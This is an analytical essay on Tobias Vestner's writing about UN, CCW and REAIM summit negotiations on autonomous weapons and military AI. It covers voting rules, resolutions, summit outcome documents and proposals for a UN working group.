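# Tobias Vestner on UN discussions of autonomous weapons and military AI governance

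## Who Tobias Vestner is and how the UN forums work

Tobias Vestner is a specialist in international law and security who studies how governments discuss autonomous weapons and other military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). He directs the Research and Policy Advice Department of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation that trains and advises officials, and has headed its Security and Law Programme since 2016. The Graduate Institute's *Curriculum Vitae* lists law degrees from Lausanne and Geneva, a master's in foreign service from Georgetown University and a doctorate in international relations, completed in 2024. Earlier he advised the Swiss government on arms exports and took part in the UN negotiations of the Arms Trade Treaty, according to *Tobias Vestner*, his profile at CISAC, the Stanford security centre where he is an affiliate. He has analysed military AI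 diplomacy mainly in four articles for Just Security, an online journal of law and national security. He wrote *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (March 2023) with Juliette François-Blouin, then a project officer at the GCSP. He wrote the other three with Simon Cleobury, the GCSP's head of arms control and disarmament: *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context* (September 2024), *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (February 2026) and *AI in the Military Domain* (July 2026).

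Vestner wrote each of the four articles with a co-author, so the positions in them belong to both. They are not the GCSP's positions, as the centre noted in a disclaimer when it reposted Vestner and Cleobury's July 2026 article. The articles follow talks in an expert group in Geneva, in the UN General Assembly and at the REAIM summits, which governments have held outside the UN since 2023. Much of their argument is about procedure: who may take part, who can block a decision, and whether the result is binding.

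### Autonomous weapons and military AI

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. For example, a soldier might launch a drone towards a stretch of road, where it recognises a tank from its sensor data and strikes it without anyone approving that strike.

AI in the military domain (AIMD) is the UN's term for all military uses of AI, a much wider category than LAWS. When the UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views, the uses they named included logistics, training, cyber defence, peacekeeping and intelligence, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. AI is also used to help select targets. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous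 weapons, describes a system that Israel used in Gaza to suggest human targets. Such a system is military AI, but it is not a LAWS if a person then decides on each attack, however hurriedly, so talks confined to LAWS would miss it.

States have not agreed on a legal definition of LAWS, and their disagreements about wording are largely about which weapons the definition should cover. Bruun and colleagues write that in the 2025 Geneva talks, China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", which is in the expert group's mandate. Most states wanted to drop it. They argued that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon, and that the word might leave a loophole for systems that injure people or destroy objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggested resolving this by adding text to clarify that a weapon is not excluded merely because its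 use need not kill. Israel and the United States supported this at first.

States also disagreed about whether to include the verb "identify", a choice that would affect which weapons a future agreement covers. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target, because leaving out the word might bring guided missiles into the talks. Others, including New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could narrow the talks too far.

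### The expert group in Geneva

The LAWS talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with 128 parties. The convention itself is a framework, and its five protocols contain the bans and restrictions. They cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest, so a protocol on LAWS would bind only the states that chose to accept it. Fourteen states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, submitted a draft "Protocol VI" in 2023.

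The CCW's parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS in 2016, and it has led the work since 2017. Vestner and Cleobury explain that only the 128 parties can vote, although every state and non-governmental actors may attend. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement for 42 parties that were ready to move towards negotiations. Kiribati and Thailand also endorsed it, but as observers they had no part in any formal decision.

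The group works by consensus, so "voting power" is a slightly misleading phrase. One party's objection is enough to block a proposal, but a delegation that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent. The 42 parties could not have opened negotiations if even one party had objected.

Many people blame this rule for the lack of progress in arms control. Many states, however, still see it as a vital protection of their national security, and Vestner and Cleobury think this explains why many major military powers want the LAWS talks to stay in the CCW. There is also a reasonable case for the rule beyond self-interest, because the states most likely to build the weapons have at least acquiesced to any text adopted under it, while a text they reject may never affect those weapons. The drawback is that the state with the strongest objection determines how fast the talks move.

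The group's output has been modest. Vestner and François-Blouin note that it produced 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019. It has also agreed that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to LAWS, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. For 2024 to 2026, its task was to draw up, by consensus, the "elements of an instrument" on LAWS. Its mandate did not specify the type of instrument, so it left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

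The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, gathered possible wording in a "rolling text" that he updated as the talks went on. It covers the description of LAWS, humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures to ensure compliance, and accountability. Support has grown for a two-tier structure, which would ban LAWS that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law and restrict all others. Bruun and colleagues found states still divided over which systems and uses belong in which tier. The CCW's Review Conference of November 2026 was to decide what would follow the mandate.

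### The General Assembly route

By the time Vestner and François-Blouin wrote in 2023, slow progress in Geneva had already raised the question of moving the discussions to another forum, and they named the UN General Assembly as a candidate. The Assembly has 193 members, each with one vote. All of them have missions in New York, but some have none in Geneva. The Assembly can also discuss issues that don't fit well in a treaty on the conduct of war, such as the use of autonomous weapons by police.

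A disarmament resolution is voted on twice. Its sponsors first submit a draft to the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, which includes every member state. The committee votes in the autumn, often on individual paragraphs as well as the whole draft. The full Assembly, called the plenary, votes again, usually in December. The two counts differ because some delegations miss a vote or change their position. In 2025, 169 states took part in the committee vote on LAWS and 177 in the plenary vote.

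Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority of the Assembly members present and voting for "important questions", which include recommendations on the maintenance of international peace and security. A simple majority is enough for other questions and for votes in committee. Vestner and Cleobury cite Article 18 when they write that the Assembly's rules "only require a simple majority", but that is incomplete. A resolution on LAWS or AIMD could well need two thirds in the plenary, and the AIMD resolutions have "international peace and security" in their title.

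The omission has made no practical difference so far. Abstentions do not count as votes, so even the most contested of the 2025 texts on military AI passed with 93 per cent, with 118 states for and 9 against. It could matter for a disputed proposal to open treaty negotiations. If 150 states voted yes or no, the sponsors would need 100 of them under a two-thirds rule and 76 under a simple majority. Under either rule, no single state can block the Assembly, unlike in Geneva.

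A UN General Assembly resolution does not, however, oblige states to do what the Assembly asks. On disarmament, the Charter lets the Assembly make recommendations to states, but the Assembly can give instructions only to the UN's own bodies. Its resolutions use different verbs for the two. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Assembly "decides" to hold two days of consultations in New York and "requests" the Secretary-General's support. Ninety-six states took part in the consultations in May 2025. The Assembly also "calls upon" the GGE to fulfil its mandate, preferably by the end of 2025, but the GGE carried on into 2026. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to "work towards completing" the elements, and gave no date.

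These are the resolutions from 2023 to 2025 on autonomous weapons and military AI. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives both the committee and plenary votes for that year. The 2024 committee count comes from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, and the plenary totals for 2023 and 2024 come from a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

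| Resolution | Subject and main sponsor | Votes (for–against–abstaining) | What it set in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (December 2023) | LAWS; Austria | Plenary: 152 in favour | An agenda item and a report by the Secretary-General, to which 73 states contributed |
| 79/62 (December 2024) | LAWS; Austria | First Committee: 161–3–13. Plenary: 166 in favour | Two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025 |
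| 79/239 (December 2024) | AIMD; Netherlands and South Korea | Plenary: large majority in favour | An agenda item and a report by the Secretary-General, to which 31 states contributed |
| 80/57 (December 2025) | LAWS; Austria | First Committee: 156–5–8. Plenary: 164–6–7 | No new meeting; a call to complete the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 80/58 (December 2025) | AIMD; Netherlands and South Korea | First Committee: 163–5–5. Plenary: 167–5–5 | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 |
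| Draft L.56 (adopted December 2025) | AI in nuclear command; Mexico | First Committee: 115–8–44. Plenary: 118–9–44 | No new process; a demand for human control over nuclear command systems |

Accounts of the 2025 committee vote on AIMD differ slightly. Vestner and Cleobury date it to October, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports 166 states in favour. The official record, the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), dates the vote to 6 November and reports 163 in favour.

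The three texts of 2025 passed by large majorities but met considerable resistance from the states that matter most for the subject. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Russia, Israel, North Korea and the United States among the opponents of all three. China abstained on the LAWS text. No state with nuclear weapons supported Mexico's resolution, and France and the United Kingdom voted against it.

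The LAWS resolutions also leave the main work to the GGE in Geneva. The New York consultations of May 2025 had to support the GGE's mandate, and most states there considered the CCW the most suitable forum for the time being. No such body existed for AIMD, and the Assembly moved within a year from collecting views to convening a meeting.

### Binding law and soft norms

A legally binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. Vestner and Cleobury point out that the Assembly can adopt one. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final negotiating conference in March 2013. This is the clearest precedent for moving a weapons treaty out of a forum where one state can block it. States can also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as they did for the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines and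 the 2008 convention on cluster munitions.

Adopting a treaty settles its wording, but each state must then decide whether to join. Once a state joins, the other parties can hold it to its legal obligations, even after a change of government. A treaty does not bind states that stay out. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 74 parties in October 2025, and none of them had nuclear weapons. States can also withdraw from a treaty after joining, and in 2025 several countries were reportedly preparing to leave the mine convention.

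Soft norms are principles, declarations and recommendations that guide states without legally binding them. The GGE's 11 principles are an example. So is most of what is called responsible AI, an approach that governs the design, testing and use of military AI through principles and practices, without necessarily banning any system. Governments can agree on soft norms faster than on a treaty, and can involve the companies and researchers who build the technology. The norms can also have practical effects. In 2021, all 30 countries then in NATO accepted a set of AI principles, and the alliance later created a review board and began work on a certification standard.

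But a state that ignores a soft norm breaks no law and may face few consequences. Stop Killer Robots called the commitments from the first REAIM summit weak, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned at the summit whether responsible AI could prevent unethical military uses at all. Vestner and François-Blouin were more hopeful, and thought the new agenda might lead to industry standards and national regulations, and eventually to legally or politically binding instruments.

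How much a new treaty would add depends partly on what existing law already requires. Humanitarian law applies to every weapon, and some states think it is sufficient for LAWS. In the GGE, Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that it already implicitly requires human control and judgment. The United States replied that these are useful guidance on how to comply, but not a legal requirement. If Austria is right, a protocol on human control would mostly spell out a duty states already have, and even a soft norm could help clarify it. On the American view, making human control obligatory would take new law, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined.

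## 2023 to February 2026: from summit norms to the General Assembly

### The Hague and the Call to Action

The first REAIM summit met in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Netherlands organised it with South Korea. About 2,000 people attended from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. Most of the programme consisted of open panels, but on the second day representatives of 80 states, many of them ministers, held a closed meeting. Afterwards the Dutch foreign minister announced a joint text, the Call to Action. Vestner and François-Blouin count 57 supporting states, including the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom. The organisers had not invited Russia.

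States committed to very little by joining the Call. In its 25 points (REAIM, 2023), they agreed to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions, and they invited one another to write national strategies and share good practice. They also acknowledged that armed forces that adopt AI late may be at a disadvantage, while those that adopt it without enough testing may cause unintended harm. The text does not contain the word "weapon" or name any use of AI that the signatories would give up. Vestner and François-Blouin called it "relatively unspecific" on concrete measures. They found a Political Declaration that the United States presented at the same summit more ambitious. Its 12 guidelines included conducting legal reviews and having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons.

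They still thought responsible AI could become a shared framework for the legal and ethical problems of military AI. The United States had adopted ethical principles for it in 2020, Britain and France had their own policies, and NATO's members had agreed on common principles. A summit could therefore offer other countries an approach that several armed forces were already trying to apply. The panels in The Hague also spent more time on implementation than on definitions. Companies attended too. The firms behind the Future Combat Air System, Europe's largest defence project, had created an expert commission on responsible use, while others seemed to sell their products with little transparency or concern for ethics.

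Vestner and François-Blouin had doubts about who would take part. Judging by the organisers and speakers, the agenda was largely Western. China had endorsed the Call but might prefer to regulate military AI another way, and Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* noted that China recommended working through the UN. Brazil, India and South Africa attended without endorsing. Vestner and Cleobury later explained that these three supported the summit but were cautious about building norms outside the UN. Austria did not endorse the Call either. Vestner and François-Blouin could not tell whether countries that wanted a ban on LAWS, such as Austria, Brazil and South Africa, would see the initiative as helping or threatening their goals. A week after the summit, Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a legally binding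 instrument.

### The objection from supporters of a treaty

*'Responsible AI' in the Military Domain*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that talk of responsible AI could weaken the case for prohibitions. Because "responsible" has no agreed definition, each government can define it for itself, and will probably do so in a way that its own practice satisfies. Common rules then look unnecessary because a national code of conduct seems sufficient. Governments may also start to treat their own uses of AI as responsible and their rivals' as irresponsible, which turns rule-making into a zero-sum contest. To support this argument, the post quotes Vestner and François-Blouin's description of the Call as unspecific. Stop Killer Robots also complained that governments had stopped well short of calling for negotiations on new law.

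Vestner and François-Blouin report the campaign's criticism but do not rebut it. They concede that the Call is vague, but value it because a large group of states committed itself to keeping the subject on the international agenda. They hope that this agenda may "eventually" produce binding instruments. They do not explain how that would happen, and the states most comfortable with voluntary principles have the least reason to accept binding ones. But the GGE had made little progress towards a ban in the years before the first summit, so the summits can hardly be the main cause of the deadlock.

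### Seoul and the forecast about the Assembly

After the Hague summit, the two organisers held workshops for governments and experts in Singapore, Santiago, Istanbul and Nairobi, and one online for Europe and North America. The Dutch government also set up a Global Commission. According to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), its tasks included working out how to define military AI and the conditions for governing it well. A second summit followed in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024.

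Vestner and Cleobury published their preview of it four days before it opened. They forecast that the General Assembly "may play a greater role in this space" over the next few years, possibly with new processes on both LAWS and responsible AI. The Assembly's near-universal membership addressed the complaint about norms made elsewhere, and it had greater formal powers than a summit. Austria's first resolution on LAWS had led to a report in which the Secretary-General repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. Vestner and Cleobury concluded that conditions were in place for the Assembly "to take over" if the GGE could not agree to start negotiations.

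The forecast about military AI came true within weeks, when the Netherlands and South Korea introduced their first resolution on the subject. It was partly reporting, because Vestner and Cleobury had spoken to diplomats and organisers and wrote in the same article that the hosts planned such a resolution for October. Their expectation for LAWS was a harder test, and by February 2026 they acknowledged that Austria's initiative had not become a "launch pad" for a new Assembly process. They had also suggested that the First Committee might create a separate agenda cluster for military AI, but in 2025 it still dealt with the subject under "Other Disarmament Issues".

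In their preview of the Seoul summit, Vestner and Cleobury wrote that 35 countries, including China, had already negotiated and agreed on the outcome document, the Blueprint for Action. About 60 states endorsed it, but China was among roughly 30 that sent a representative and did not, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. The text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), has 20 points and is more specific than the Call. It lists AI-enabled weapons and decision-support systems as uses that deserve attention, and it describes human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons as "especially crucial". Vestner and Cleobury later cited that passage as China's main reason for objecting.

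### What human control would involve

Governments at both summits agreed that humans should stay responsible, but did not settle what a person must know or be able to do. The GCSP (2024) pressed the GGE on this point in a statement at the group's first session that year. The statement gives the centre's position, not Vestner's own. The centre warned of "nominal" control, in which a person formally approves what a machine proposes but has no real chance to question it. Research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestions, shows that this problem gets worse as systems become more autonomous. The GCSP therefore wanted states to define control as requiring a human who understands the context and has the mental and physical capacity to challenge the system. It asked them to consider including such clarifications in any instrument the group produced, and to discuss how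 to verify compliance. It also said that the CCW "continues to be the appropriate format" for the talks, although it wanted the group to pay more attention to the growing pressure for regulation from outside.

Vestner, writing alone, approached the same problem through military orders in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Rules of engagement are instructions about when, where and how forces may use force or particular capabilities. He argues that they suit AI because commanders can combine legal, political and ethical limits in them, tailor them to a particular system and mission, and change them as events develop. They could confine a system to certain areas or tasks, require direct control in one situation and allow supervision in another, or require an operator to consult a superior when the system encounters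 a situation it wasn't tested for.

Vestner writes that rules of engagement can help to implement "existing and potential future international law", so on his account they would be as useful after a treaty as before it. He does not propose them as an alternative to a treaty, though the title might suggest that. They also could not replace one, because each state writes its own rules and can rewrite them for the next mission, which gives other governments little assurance.

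### The American reversal

The United States had helped drive the first two summits. Its own Political Declaration had 54 signatories by September 2024, and the declaration's working groups gave governments a closed setting where they could speak more openly than at the UN. That work stopped after the change of administration in 2025. That autumn, the United States voted against the Assembly's resolution on military AI, having supported the previous year's. In an article published in February 2026, the week of the third summit, Vestner and Cleobury called this a "paradigm shift" for REAIM.

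In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, the administration warned that the resolution could lead to a global regime with "centralized control" over a critical technology and over American forces. It said that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The resolution itself only arranged a three-day exchange of views, so the administration was objecting to what the talks might lead to.

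Vestner and Cleobury see a broader rejection. They point to the National Defense Strategy, which, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also notes, dismisses the rules-based international order as a "cloud-castle" abstraction, and to President Trump's remark that he does not "need international law". They also cite the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued on 9 January. It mentions responsible AI only in a heading, which calls for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". They add that the strategy reduces the limits on military AI to "any lawful use". This reading is a little loose, because the phrase is contract wording meant to stop AI suppliers from forbidding lawful uses. The strategy supports their point better where it tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment",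 and where it lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove.

In its explanation of vote, however, the United States praised its own ethical principles for military AI and said it would welcome engagement with other nations "outside the UN". Taken at face value, this left room for REAIM, which is outside the UN and whose third summit would test the offer.

Vestner and Cleobury thought the loss of American support had made a "norm cascade" harder to achieve. In a norm cascade, enough states adopt a norm that the rest come under growing pressure to follow. Influential states matter most to that process, and with the United States withdrawn and Russia excluded, no major military power was strongly engaged in REAIM. Vestner and Cleobury thought China was unlikely to step in. Much of the world's AI technology also comes from the United States, so a norm adopted by every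 other state would still not cover many of the companies that build the systems.

They still saw a use for the summits. REAIM could take over the practical exchanges that the Political Declaration had begun, in which governments compare how they test systems, train personnel and carry out legal reviews. This could clarify existing norms and help armed forces absorb them, even if few new states joined. The summits could remain a regular meeting point or, more ambitiously, grow into a permanent, year-round dialogue between governments, companies and researchers. Horowitz and Kahn argue similarly in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that middle powers created REAIM and can carry it on without worrying too much about how far Washington and Beijing take part.

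### The result at A Coruña

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that 85 states attended and 35 endorsed the outcome document, Pathways to Action, on the day. A later list, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names, and neither the United States nor China is among them.

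| Summit | Outcome document | States attending | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 80 at the government meeting | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 90 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No |

Vestner and Cleobury had called the Blueprint "light" on implementation, and Pathways to Action is much more practical. In it, states encourage one another to appoint a national official for responsible AI, keep audit trails, report incidents, and test systems for their specific intended uses (REAIM, 2026). They also agree to consider crisis-communication arrangements. Most of these provisions include softening words such as "consider", "encourage" or "as appropriate".

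Delegates linked the fall in support to tension between the United States and Europe, which they told Waldersee had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. If diplomatic tension was the cause, support may recover, but if the practical content was, REAIM may lose more states the more it concentrates on implementation, as Vestner and Cleobury recommend. Lack of interest in military AI is unlikely to explain every name missing from the Spanish list, since Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are not on it but had all co-sponsored the Assembly's 2025 resolution on the subject despite American opposition.

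The American absence also weakens the idea that Washington objected only to the UN as a venue. China did not endorse the document even though the drafters left out the passage on nuclear weapons. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, the document omits three of the Global Commission's five core recommendations. These include a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons and a permanent dialogue mechanism, which resembles Vestner and Cleobury's more ambitious plan for REAIM. Nobody had announced a fourth summit when this one closed, though Kenya has since offered to host one in April 2027, according to RSIS (2026).

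The list of 45 is also relevant to the objection that responsible AI draws states away from prohibitions. Twenty-two of the states on it had joined Brazil's statement of September 2025 in favour of moving towards negotiations on LAWS. Austria, which had stayed out of the Call in 2023, endorsed Pathways to Action, and so did Ecuador, Panama and the Philippines, three sponsors of the draft protocol on autonomous weapons. These governments evidently do not think they have to choose between responsible AI and prohibitions. However, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa are still not on the list, and a state can support both efforts while putting most of its energy into the easier one.

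### The forecast about the GGE's mandate

In February 2026 the most important decision was still ahead. The GGE's mandate would run out at the end of the year, and Vestner and Cleobury expected the next one to determine what happened to LAWS in the General Assembly and also to the wider talks on military AI. The authors also thought that the Assembly's meeting on military AI, planned for June 2026, might prepare the way for an open-ended working group. Their reasoning about the two tracks runs as follows:

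1. If the GGE receives a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, there is no need for an Assembly process on LAWS.
2. If its new mandate falls short of that, there will be loud calls to pursue a treaty through the Assembly.
3. If states then take the Assembly route for LAWS, they are unlikely to agree to a second formal process on AIMD.
4. States would then have to decide whether to merge the two subjects or let REAIM's agenda wait while they concentrate on LAWS.

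The authors give no probabilities, but the weaker mandate was always more likely. In 2024 they had listed India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as opposed to any new binding instrument, and any one of these states could prevent a full mandate. The second step is also fairly safe to predict, since it requires only that supporters of a treaty call for one, and many were already doing so.

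The third step is easier to dispute, and the authors offer no argument for it. One plausible reason is that small delegations would struggle to staff two sets of negotiations. Governments also seem less prepared to discuss military AI, since far fewer sent the Secretary-General their views on it than on LAWS. But different countries sponsor the two efforts, Austria for LAWS and the Netherlands and South Korea for military AI, and neither side has an obvious reason to give way to the other. The Assembly had already adopted resolutions on both subjects two years running, although none of them created a formal negotiating body.

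Vestner and Cleobury expect binding law to be easier to adopt in the Assembly, which does not need consensus. They say less about what such a treaty would achieve if the main military powers refused to join it. The advantage also depends on the rules states choose for the negotiations, because a conference that works by consensus, as the final Arms Trade Treaty conference did, can stall in the same way as the GGE.

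## July 2026: the proposal for a UN working group in Geneva

In February 2026, Vestner and Cleobury thought that the General Assembly's coming meeting on military AI might prepare the way for an open-ended working group (OEWG), a body that the Assembly creates and every UN member may join. In July, after the meeting, they recommended creating one. Much of their Just Security article, *AI in the Military Domain: Multilateralism at a Crossroad*, is about how such a group would fit with the existing talks and whether the United States and Russia would take part.

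### The June exchanges

States met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for "informal exchanges", the first UN meeting on military AI as a whole. The Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsored the General Assembly resolution behind the meeting, had kept the format modest. Small Wars Journal's *The UN’s (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (2026), by the Singaporean defence analyst Cheyenne Ong, describes how delegations negotiated it the previous autumn. Some asked what kind of meeting it would be, and others wanted confirmation that the talks would not prejudge their later positions. A suggestion to hold webinars got a lukewarm response, and the sponsors settled on "exchanges", which seemed broad enough for most delegations. Participants did not have to agree on anything, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) only had to write a factual summary for the First Committee.

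Many governments from different regions attended the meeting, including Russia, China and India, but the United States stayed away. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta write in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that Israel and most of the sector's big technology companies did not actively take part either. According to NDTV, India's ambassador told the meeting that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines".

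UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications* (2026), the official agenda, is mostly about substantive issues. Three of the thirteen sessions follow an AI system from design to decommissioning. Others cover terminology, training for countries with less expertise, and the links between AI and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The agenda includes one hour for proposals for new norms and two for next steps. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that many participants feared AI would speed up combat decisions and leave less time for human judgment. Speakers discussed the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used earlier in the year to help identify targets in Iran. Suggested responses ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people.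 Russia opposed any binding measure.

Vestner and Cleobury nevertheless thought the meeting was essentially about process. They report that most states wanted a new, universal process at the UN and that many saw an OEWG as the obvious choice, and they conclude that there is now "a clear direction of travel". Klare, however, found broad agreement only that further consultations would be useful, and Joris and colleagues write that no consensus had formed on where the talks should go next. These accounts can all be true, because a majority can want a working group without everyone agreeing to it. But neither Klare nor Joris and colleagues mention a majority for an OEWG, so the evidence for one comes from Vestner and Cleobury's report.

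### Too many forums and an awkward calendar

Vestner and Cleobury think governments have spread discussion of the subject over too many forums. A system that suggests targets to an officer, for example, falls outside the talks on LAWS. It is a natural topic for REAIM, but Russia has no seat there, and the Assembly has no formal body to discuss it. Vestner and Cleobury fear that this arrangement causes confusion and scatters effort, and that governments will eventually lose momentum.

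Vestner and Cleobury recommend an OEWG that would focus on "specific aspects of armed forces' use of AI" and produce non-binding recommendations. At the June meeting, several states had suggested limiting the group to particular topics, such as the design of responsible systems, or confidence-building measures (steps like exchanging information to reduce suspicion between armed forces). Vestner and Cleobury acknowledge that many states want binding law, starting with LAWS, but they do not propose that the new group negotiate it.

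The UN's cybersecurity talks are a useful precedent for what such a group can produce. An open-ended working group there agreed on eight voluntary confidence-building measures, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*. The Assembly has since replaced that group with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. Vestner and Cleobury mention the cyber group only as one of several recent working groups that have left diplomats with "process fatigue".

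That fatigue is also an argument against their proposal. An OEWG would not close the GGE or end the REAIM summits, so it would at first add another forum to a list the authors already consider too long. They hope it would become a "center of gravity" for the rest. For that to happen, the Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsor the Assembly resolution and also back REAIM, would have to bring the summits' work into the new group. States would also need to agree on what to leave to the GGE. The authors say that all this "will need to be thought through", but do not propose a division of labour.

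The order of meetings in 2026 made the proposal harder to carry out. States could launch an OEWG in the First Committee, which was due to meet in October. The CCW's Review Conference would not decide the GGE's future until 16 to 20 November, and the First Committee has no say in that decision. If states created an OEWG in October, they would have to set its mandate without knowing whether talks on LAWS would continue in Geneva. If the GGE then failed, supporters of a treaty might want a second General Assembly process for LAWS, and in February Vestner and Cleobury had thought it unlikely that states would agree to two. Austria, which sponsored the LAWS resolutions, was also waiting for the result in Geneva.

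Vestner and Cleobury present this as a choice between launching a process that might or might not help the GGE and waiting at the risk of losing time and momentum. Waiting would probably mean a delay of about a year, until the First Committee's next session. They do not discuss a middle course, in which the Assembly would convene another round of informal exchanges to keep governments talking without settling the mandate of a permanent group.

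### The United States, Russia and China

Vestner and Cleobury consider it "almost certain" that the current American administration would not engage directly with any UN process on military AI. They cite the administration's vote against the 2025 resolution, its absence in June and its conduct in the UN Disarmament Commission (UNDC), where all 193 member states discuss disarmament and agree on recommendations by consensus. Flatoff (2026), in *UN Disarmament Commission Suspends Meeting over U.S. Objections*, reports that in April 2026 the United States refused to have emerging technology on the agenda and wanted the commission to drop its working group on the subject. The commission suspended its opening meeting and turned to informal talks about its working methods, so it could not complete a three-year cycle of work. The working group had met seven times the previous year with no apparent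 American objection to the topic.

Russia also voted against the resolution, but it came to Geneva and submitted a working paper. The Russian Federation (2026) accepted a dialogue on military AI in principle, provided it was between governments, open to all of them and based on consensus. It called the REAIM summits "destructive", arguing that a small circle of states would work out standards there and impose them on everyone else. It also objected to the idea of responsible AI, asking who would decide which uses are responsible. The same complaint has come from critics who want much stricter rules than Russia does.

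Russia proposed the UNDC as the forum. Vestner and Cleobury call this "perhaps" mischievous, since Russia knew that the United States had just prevented the commission from meeting formally and would probably object again. That may partly explain the choice, but the UNDC also suits Russia's stated interests because it includes every state, can only make recommendations, and lets any member block them. Small Wars Journal reports that some delegations had already suggested the UNDC during the negotiations of autumn 2025, months before the American objection.

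Vestner and Cleobury leave out a more important part of the paper, in which the Russian Federation described the GGE as the "optimal platform" for substantive work and wanted it to continue after 2026. It called a new OEWG "impractical", arguing that states would first have to negotiate its working arrangements and that the UN is short of money. Russia is one of the two governments Vestner and Cleobury most hope to bring in, and it directly objects to their recommendation. It could still attend an OEWG. Vestner and Cleobury expect it to do so, if only to stop decisions it dislikes, and its behaviour in the cyber talks supports that expectation. Russia takes part in the Global Mechanism and contested the election of the mechanism's first chair, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism on ICT*.

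China voted for the resolution, attended the exchanges and supported a new UN process. While the United States was absent, China accused it of weak oversight of American AI companies. Vestner and Cleobury still expect China to be cautious about anything that would soon limit its military advantages. Its record on LAWS also suggests caution, as it publicly favours a treaty but abstained on the Assembly's 2025 resolution.

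### Consensus as an inducement

Vestner and Cleobury suggest that the sponsors might win over Washington and Moscow with a framework that required consensus for any outcome. Both governments could then join without much risk, because they could block a text that crossed their red lines. Vestner and Cleobury stop short of recommending the rule, and list the choice between consensus and a simple majority among the questions that states still have to discuss.

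This suggestion is odd because the article also reports that people often blame consensus for the lack of progress in arms control. The article does not address the tension, but there is a reasonable way to resolve it. A treaty can be worth having without the major powers because it at least binds the states that join. Recommendations on military AI bind nobody and would probably change little if the largest armed forces rejected them, so less is lost by requiring those states' agreement. The Assembly could also create the group without their consent.

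The events in the UNDC are a serious problem for the idea. The United States could already veto the commission's recommendations, yet it still used the consensus rule to keep the topic off the agenda. The sponsors of an OEWG could guard against a repeat by writing its topics and timetable into the Assembly resolution, but they would still face the American objection to the venue. In its explanation of vote, the United States promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", and a different voting rule would not move the talks out of the UN.

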